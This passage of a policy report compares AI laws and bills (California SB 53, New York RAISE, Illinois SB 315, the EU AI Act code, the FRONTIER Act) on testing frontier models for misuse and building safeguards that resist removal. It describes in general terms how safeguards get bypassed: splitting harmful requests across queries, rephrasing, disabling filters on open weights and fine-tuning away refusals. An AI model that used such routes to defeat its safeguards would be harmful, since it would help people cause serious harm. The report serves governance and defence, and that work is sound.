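# Legal duties on AI developers to test for misuse and to build safeguards that resist removal

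## What the two duties ask of a developer

Laws and bills on advanced AI increasingly place two duties on developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. A developer must test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by assisting with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It must also build safeguards against that use that still work when people try to bypass or remove them. Statutes usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

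The first duty concerns misuse-relevant capabilities, which are things a model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm. Libraries and search engines already provide much dangerous information, so testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model than without it. A related idea, marginal risk, is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that only matches what anyone can get cheaply elsewhere adds little marginal risk, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small additions can compound into a large one over successive releases.

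The second duty concerns safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop harmful use. How well a safeguard resists removal depends on where the developer puts it, and the options for placing it depend on what a model physically is.

### Weights and what surrounds them

A modern AI model's core is its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During training, computers process very large amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it costs far less. Developers fine-tune a model to make it helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone else who has the weights can fine-tune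 the model to undo that teaching.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the developer's own or contracted machines, and users can reach the model only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers have good reasons to release weights. Outside researchers can study the model directly, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and speakers of less common languages can adapt the model to their needs.

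A developer can train a safeguard into a model's weights or place it around the model. Refusal training and leaving hazardous material out of the training data are safeguards of the first kind, while filters, user checks and monitoring are of the second. The US company Anthropic sells two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that have identical weights but different safeguards around them, according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to the general public and has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations, with some of those blocks relaxed. A thief who copied the weights of either product would have the same model, without any of the blocks that distinguish the two.

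### One harmful request, hosted and downloaded

When a person asks a hosted model for help producing a biological weapon, the request first meets an input filter. This is typically a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts text into allowed and blocked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of such defences, describes an earlier design with one classifier for prompts and another for the model's responses. If the input filter flags a request, the main model does not answer it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed flagged requests to a weaker model and told the user. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), puts the share of sessions affected at under 5% on average.

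If the person disguises the request as ordinary research and the filter misses it, the model's training should still lead it to refuse. Developers can make these refusals stricter for some users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flagged as potentially high risk.

If the model also fails to refuse and starts to answer, an output filter checks the text and can block it. This second check helps because an innocent-looking question can still produce a plainly dangerous reply.

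Account monitoring can detect misuse that shows up only across many exchanges, such as when someone splits a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. Partly to detect such patterns, Anthropic began in June 2026 to keep all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. A developer that finds abuse can close the account.

Throughout this sequence the user controls little beyond the wording of the request, while the developer can change any layer after release or withdraw the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked, in more than 99% of cases, a bypass described in an Amazon report, according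 to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*.

Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and sends the same request to a copy on a rented machine. No filter checks the request or the answer unless the person has installed one. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and a business building an honest product may well want them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can trivially disable them. The model's trained refusal is the only one of these protections that came with the download. It may work at first, but the person can rephrase the request as often as they like, with no account to lose, or fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing. The developer never learns of the request.

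Tampering here means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release to remove a safeguard. Tamper resistance is how much effort, skill and money it takes to do this while keeping the model useful. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal difficult. If this is right, no developer could comply with a law requiring permanent safeguards in released weights, and a workable duty has to be about how difficult removal is.

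Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They therefore see the danger from frontier models as concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people with no special skill to download. This already happens with less capable models. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

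A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then reverted to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

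The difference between hosted and downloaded models is smaller than this comparison makes it look. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the programming interface, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override the model's safety training. If a hosted model's weights were stolen, the risks would be roughly those of an open release, and the thief would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a company. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but the safeguards a developer places around a hosted model work only while the weights are secure.

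### How testing and safeguards depend on each other

A developer cannot decide how strong its safeguards must be until it knows what the model can do. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. This hindered legitimate users, including doctors and students. Two months later, Anthropic had retrained the classifier to better distinguish harmless questions from risky ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced diversions of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. OpenAI likewise strengthened its protections for GPT-6 Astra after judging that the model could find and exploit unknown security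 flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Many developers decide in advance how they will respond to test results by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt to release. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one, and it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

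The durability of the safeguards determines which version of the model needs testing. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score close to zero on a test made of them, whatever it knows, because the score measures its refusal training. To measure the underlying capability, Anthropic also has a version without safeguards, which it calls "helpful-only." Testers also have to try hard to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, because a half-hearted attempt produces a reassuring result that means little. Red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers, can instead target the safeguards to show how hard they are to defeat.

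Tse and colleagues argue that a developer can assess a hosted model as it intends to run it, with refusals, filters and monitoring in place, but should assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights by fine-tuning. They call the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed the safety gap, and they cite evidence that it widens as models grow. A developer planning to publish a larger model therefore cannot assume that refusal training that sufficed for its last one will cover the same share of the danger.

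Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and fewer controls remain. The case for a lower level is hard to dispute, but they leave how much lower to an overall judgement that also depends on how well society could absorb the harm.

### Promises, published policies and minimum standards

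Both duties can bind a developer loosely or tightly, depending on who decides their content and who can enforce it.

A voluntary commitment is a promise the company makes and can change. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025. Many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, under which the company will apply specified protections if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Companies have kept such promises unevenly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes how Meta released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework, though Meta had not promised in the framework to publish one.

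A duty to publish and follow one's own policy makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. California's SB 53 is broadly this type of law. A regulator can act if the company breaks its policy, and outsiders can at least read what the company committed to. A minimum standard goes further by requiring every covered developer to reach a set level of testing or protection, whatever its own policy says.

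Suppose a developer's policy calls for two weeks of biological testing before each release, and the team cuts this to one week to meet a launch date. If the policy is voluntary, the company risks embarrassment. If the company has a legal duty to follow its published policy, it has broken the law. The next year, it changes the policy to one week and tests for one week. It now complies with that duty, unless the law restricts such changes. If the law instead required at least two weeks of testing, the company would be in breach both times.

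There is a reasonable case for letting companies decide, for now, what their policies contain. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and the methods for judging safeguards are still immature. But Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. A duty to publish and follow a policy does not prevent this, since a company can comply by following a weak policy. The argument for a minimum standard is strongest for open weights, because a single careless release cannot be undone.

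A developer may be subject to several kinds of obligation at once. Anthropic, for example, has its own Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework for the rules of California and the European Union. Whatever the kind of obligation, someone has to check that the developer meets it. An evaluator independent of the developer can test the model or audit the developer's safety work, but a voluntary commitment does not give the evaluator a right of access.

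A developer first works out what the law requires, then chooses which capabilities to test for and tests both the model and its safeguards. If it plans to publish the weights, it must also make the safeguards harder to remove before it decides whether to release them. Legislators and regulators write minimum standards and check that developers have met them.

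## What laws in force and pending bills require

As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act bind developers of frontier models. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the FRONTIER Act, a detailed federal proposal, is still a bill.

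The three state laws share a template and much of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three, calls them a de facto national standard because developers will run frontier models in all three states. The European rules require more, as did two earlier American bills before legislators or governors cut them back or stopped them.

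### Which developers the rules reach

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The count includes any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer" and has light duties, chiefly to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

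The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk" and is therefore subject to its strictest duties. Developers can follow the European Commission's code of practice to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* opens with a statement by the experts who led its drafting. They wrote the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They ask the Commission to raise the threshold or add tests based on capability.

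Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous an open release would be, because a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. A developer with $400 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier state duties regardless of what its model can do. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would partly address this by also counting spending. A developer would be "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

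Computing power is also an imperfect guide, and it gets worse as developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. California's legislature acknowledged this. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The FRONTIER Act handles the problem less well because it would let a federal official raise the thresholds but not lower them. It would also tell that official to take advances in efficiency into account, even though such advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

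None of these rules is likely to apply to a person who downloads an open-weight model and strips out its safeguards. California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and removing refusal training takes a tiny fraction of the 10²⁶-operation threshold. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Any legal duty to prevent removal would therefore have to fall on the original developer, before release.

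### Which harms count

The state laws are concerned with "catastrophic risk", which they define almost identically. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
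- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a gap. If a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a power grid and approves each step, the attack arguably falls outside the definition because a human is overseeing the conduct. Yet developers such as OpenAI already test for and guard against this kind of misuse. The FRONTIER Act would fill the gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the first item.

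All three laws also apply a version of marginal risk, excluding risk from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite textbooks and websites, but not a rival's model. Bengio and colleagues warned that if each developer could compare its model with the last one published, every release might look harmless while the risks compounded. The FRONTIER Act keeps the exclusion but makes it less clear. Where the state laws refer to "expert-level" help with a weapon, the bill refers to help "that is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that anything an existing open-weight model offers is publicly available.

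Europe's code covers a broader set of systemic risks, including cyber offence regardless of human oversight. Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has separately banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI systems for producing child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of computing power, so it can cover a company offering a small image generator far below any frontier threshold.

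### A policy in the developer's own words

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The developer must describe how it approaches ten topics. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified text, lists among them:

- defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
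- applying mitigations based on the results;
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before deciding to deploy;
- using third parties to assess both the risks and the mitigations.

The statute does not set a threshold, name a test or specify how strong a mitigation must be. A developer could adopt a framework under which it asks its model a standard set of multiple-choice biology questions, treats any score below 90% as acceptable, and otherwise adds some refusal training. Most specialists would consider this weak, but a developer that published and followed it would have a good case that it had complied.

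A framework with no testing would be harder to defend, because the developer must describe how it assesses thresholds. Before deploying a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The law therefore implies that a large developer will assess something, but lets the developer decide what to assess and how thoroughly.

Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's approval, even to weaken their tests. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

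The most useful part of SB 53 for judging safeguards may be its rule against false statements. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company would probably be in breach if it announced that its open-weight model's safeguards withstood fine-tuning when its own tests had shown otherwise. The rule gives outsiders some reason to trust what developers publish about tamper resistance, but it does not require anyone to measure it.

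Illinois copied this structure and added an audit. SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 1, 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* directs the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section containing the framework and transparency duties. An auditor could therefore catch a company that skipped a promised test, but a company that promised a weak test and ran it would pass.

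The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework duty and audits start in 2028. The paragraph on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so a cautious developer would have its reports ready for 2027. That year, however, Illinois law will not yet require the framework under which the assessments in those reports are supposed to take place.

### Two bills that covered modified models

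American legislators have twice written stronger duties than these, and both versions dealt directly with what happens when someone changes a model.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to "covered models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before releasing one, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against such harm. These duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone else had fine-tuned using less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the fine-tuning used more operations than that and cost more than $10 million, the result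 was a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it took on the duties.

A developer planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what others could cheaply turn the model into, and could not have relied on refusal training that a short fine-tuning run would erase. Open-weight developers objected that they would be held responsible for what strangers did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no part of it is law. He argued that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

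New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* (2025), would have required a developer to describe how its testing assessed whether a model could be "misused, modified, combined with other software" or used to create another model in a way that would produce critical risk. The version that both chambers passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), reworded this requirement. It also required testing to consider whether someone could run the model with more computing power, or whether the model could evade control, in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm.

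The passed bill attached real duties to that testing. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to:

- implement a written safety and security protocol that included the testing procedure;
- record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate them;
- implement "appropriate safeguards" to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The developer could not deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. The definition of a reportable incident also covered tampering, since it included the critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". The bill also applied to some smaller models made by distillation, which is training one model on a larger model's outputs to give it similar abilities.

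Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

Her objection had some merit. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk or an appropriate safeguard, so a developer acting in good faith could not have been sure it had done enough. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the 2025 article instead of making its duties more specific, and replaced it with California's template. This removed the duties to test for misuse and modification, implement safeguards and keep replicable records, as well as the ban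 on unreasonably risky deployment and the separate rule for distilled models.

The framework duty that survived in New York is slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each one. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, including ones that require further reporting or publication. That office could ask developers to disclose how well their safeguards resisted fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether the office could require a given level of resistance, because the amended statute sets no such duty for a rule to implement.

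### The European duty to evaluate and mitigate

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the clearest duty to test now in force. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming) as part of that evaluation. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk.

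Article 55 is short, and the code of practice supplies the detail. The code is voluntary, but providers that decline to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, are still subject to Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that they comply.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory to the code must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add mitigations and repeat the process. Five of the code's measures contain most of these requirements.

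Measure 3.2 calls for model evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unanticipated behaviour, and an appendix sets standards for how to run them. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release to learn whether the risks are still acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, the signatory defines risk tiers in advance, based largely on capability, and applies them with a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

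Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough against adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The developer must consider its release and distribution strategy when judging whether safeguards are robust enough, so those that are adequate for a hosted model may not be adequate for published weights.

This is the only provision in the texts now in force that links the strength of a safeguard to how the developer releases the model. The term "sufficiently robust" is vague, and could mean withstanding an afternoon of amateur effort or a month's work by a funded team. The signatory also sets its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. But the code requires it to justify those choices and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and repeatedly ties them to the state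 of the art. A developer would struggle to defend the 90% biology quiz under that standard.

The code's monitoring provisions fit open-weight models least well. A developer can watch little besides public forums, download counts and modified versions that people upload, so the assessment before release matters more.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that no AI bill cleared by a committee over the summer had yet reached the House floor. Trahan proposed revisions in November, but the description below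 covers the bill as introduced.

Like SB 53, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework covering thresholds, assessment, mitigation and outside review. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for those frameworks, and would then review the regulations every year. Developers would therefore no longer decide alone what an adequate framework contains. How much this achieved would depend on whether the regulations specified types of test and levels of effort or only restated the list of topics.

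The bill would also require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and mitigations are adequate, not just whether it has followed them. The test is whether the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is awkward for misuse because developers expect enormous benefits from frontier models, and a large enough estimate could justify almost any risk. The test also makes it easy to weigh largely unrelated benefits and risks against each other. For example, a model's value for writing software doesn't justify weak biological safeguards if stronger ones would have few drawbacks.

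The bill would also displace much of the state legislation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill and the Under Secretary then wrote weak minimum requirements, states would have little room to impose stronger ones.

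The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It would forbid developers to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part. They would have to hand over materials on request, including the model's weights. The government, rather than the developer, would run the tests. The bill would not by itself require any particular safeguard or make release depend on a good result.

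In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The next month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. His outline is not legal text, and developers do not have to plan around it yet.

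Federal review of frontier models before release is currently voluntary, and it reportedly excludes open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### One model, first hosted and then published

The differences between these texts are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In February 2027 it offers the model in the United States and Europe through an app that filters inputs and outputs. In June it publishes the same weights for anyone to download.

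In February, California and New York law require the company to have a framework and a transparency report, and it should have a report ready for Illinois. In Europe, it must have evaluated the model and mitigated its systemic risks. If it signed the code, it must also have finalised its safety framework at least two weeks before launch.

The June release is less straightforward. The state laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing the weights is clearly a deployment. But a developer must issue a transparency report only for a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, and the weights are the same as in February. Each developer also decides, in its own framework, when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The company could therefore conclude that the June release requires no new paperwork, even though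 anyone running the weights can now leave out the filters that protected the February version.

The February report presumably described the filters as part of how the company manages catastrophic risk. Applying that description to the downloadable version could be misleading. The company can fix this by adding a sentence saying that the filters do not apply to downloaded copies. It does not have to replace the filters with anything else.

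The state frameworks must also cover cybersecurity for "unreleased model weights". Until it releases the weights in June, the company has to explain how it prevents anyone from stealing or altering them. The requirement then stops applying to this model, which is reasonable because freely available weights can't be stolen. But if someone fine-tunes a copy to remove its refusals, the company will probably have nothing to report, because the incident rules cover "unauthorized" modification that results in death or injury, and open licences usually authorise modification.

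Under Measure 5.1 of the European code, the February mitigations may have been adequate for a hosted model. After the June release of the weights, the company would very likely have to reassess the risks and show either that the safeguards inside the weights are robust enough on their own or that the model is not capable enough for their removal to matter.

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly cover weight releases like the one in June. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, and its examples include "releasing a model weight" and enabling a new fine-tuning capability. Such a modification would trigger a new transparency report. The definition is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill leaves the criteria to later regulations. Under the bill's wording, a company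 could disclose that an hour of fine-tuning removes its model's safeguards and then publish the weights anyway, unless the minimum requirements or an emergency order prevented it.

### Which texts create a duty to test, and which mention removal

| Text and status in December 2026 | Main duties fall on | Testing | Safeguards | Released or modified weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | As the developer's own framework provides | As the framework provides | Security for unreleased weights only |
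| New York RAISE Act as amended, effective January 2027 | Same | Same, described "in detail" | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from 2028 | Same | Same, with a yearly audit | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act Article 55 and code of practice, in force | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Mitigation until risks are acceptable | Under the code, robustness to fine-tuning attacks, given the release strategy |
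| FRONTIER Act as introduced, pending | Over 10²⁶ operations, $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending | Framework subject to federal minimum requirements | Same; outside review of adequacy for the largest | Releasing weights can be a "substantial modification" |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, pending | Over 10²⁶ operations | Mandatory federal programme | No set level | No set level of resistance |
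| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, replaced | Over $100 million in training compute | Testing for misuse and modification | "Appropriate safeguards" | Modification and combination with other software |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million cost | Assessment before release | Reasonable care | Duties extended to derivatives |

Article 55 is the only rule in force that requires a developer to test its model to a standard the developer did not write. The three state laws require a developer to publish a policy and follow it. The policy must include some assessment of dangerous capabilities, but a weak assessment is enough to comply. The FRONTIER Act could impose a real duty to test if the Under Secretary wrote demanding regulations, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would impose one from the start.

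Lawmakers have had less success requiring safeguards that resist removal. California and New York each passed a bill that required developers to consider modified versions of their models, but neither provision got past the governor. In the texts that now apply, resistance to removal appears only in Measure 5.1 of a voluntary EU code, as an example in a sentence about robustness. A developer that wants to publish frontier weights in Europe should treat that sentence as binding in practice, because it will have to satisfy the AI Office and the code is the most detailed account of what the office expects. A developer that releases only in the United States can lawfully publish weights without testing how long its safeguards would resist removal.

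## Choosing which capabilities to test for and what result triggers action

Legal definitions such as "more than 50 deaths" or "$1 billion in damage" describe outcomes that a developer cannot test for directly. The developer has to work back from the harm to something the model either can or cannot do, which specialists call threat modelling. The state laws leave this to each company, while the European Commission's code commits signatories to writing scenarios for each systemic risk and using them to model how the harm would come about.

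### From a legal harm to a testable capability

Threat modelling starts with an attacker and a goal. The attacker's skill and money matter because a model that would greatly improve a student's chances of success may not help a state laboratory at all. The developer then lists the steps between the attacker and the goal and looks for the one that stops most people. Tse and colleagues use the term "bottleneck capabilities" for the abilities that most directly determine whether an attacker can cause the harm.

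Suppose a criminal group of competent but unexceptional programmers wants to extort money from a regional electricity company by cutting off its customers for several days. An outage like that could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in damage. The group has to get into the company's office network, move unnoticed from there to the systems that control the equipment, disrupt the equipment, and prevent a quick recovery. If the steps are independent and the group's chances of completing them are 50%, 2%, 40% and 50% respectively, its overall chance of success is the product, 0.2%.

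A model that made the first step certain would only double the group's overall chance of success, while one that raised the second step from 2% to 50% would multiply it by 25, to one in 20. The second step is the bottleneck, so the developer can test whether a model that starts from an ordinary employee's account on a simulated and monitored company network can reach the control systems undetected, with no person directing each action. The developer also needs to set the success rate that triggers action. A threshold of 50% would be far too high, because even a 10% success rate would make the group five times as likely to succeed overall.

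These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses. Once a model raises the second step to 50%, disrupting the equipment becomes the bottleneck, and the developer needs a new test. The developer should also test the model with a person approving each step, because that kind of help is no less dangerous even though the state laws' definition of a cyberattack leaves it out.

### Biology thresholds in company policies

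The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. The table compares the biology thresholds METR recorded for three companies with the current ones in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

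| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not specified |
| Anthropic, higher | A well-resourced team | Develop a novel weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
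| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody if the model runs the equipment itself | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete production unaided | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Attackers with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
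| Microsoft, "High" | An expert, or someone with a science education | Create a novel threat (expert) or a known one (the other) | Not specified |

Most of these policies distinguish between helping a relative beginner make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. They differ more in how bad the harm must be. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, while the state laws start at 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could therefore fall short of Anthropic's threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under the state laws.

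The consequences of crossing a threshold differ too. OpenAI will not deploy a "High" model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development. Meta's policy was to stop development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. At its lower threshold, Anthropic commits to filters, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming and payments to outsiders who find flaws. At its higher threshold, it would cover more kinds of use with protections that are at least as strong.

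Anthropic also describes a more demanding standard, under which a developer would make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that an earlier version of the policy presented some of these recommendations as unilateral commitments.

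### Cyber thresholds

Cyber thresholds vary more in how testable they are. The Emirati company G42 sets its threshold at capabilities that "could facilitate cybersecurity threats", which almost any good programming model would meet. OpenAI's 2025 framework is much closer to the electricity example. It rates a model "High" if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Meta's 2025 framework referred to automated break-ins to a company-sized network protected to the best current standard. A tester could build such a network and check whether a model can break in.

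Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although the company tests its models for this ability and blocks much risky cyber work. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat its earlier models on every cyber test it reported, but saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. The company temporarily made its filters stricter than usual. That may well have been right, but without a published threshold, outsiders can't check what test result would have required a stronger response.

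### Anthropic's classifications in autumn 2026

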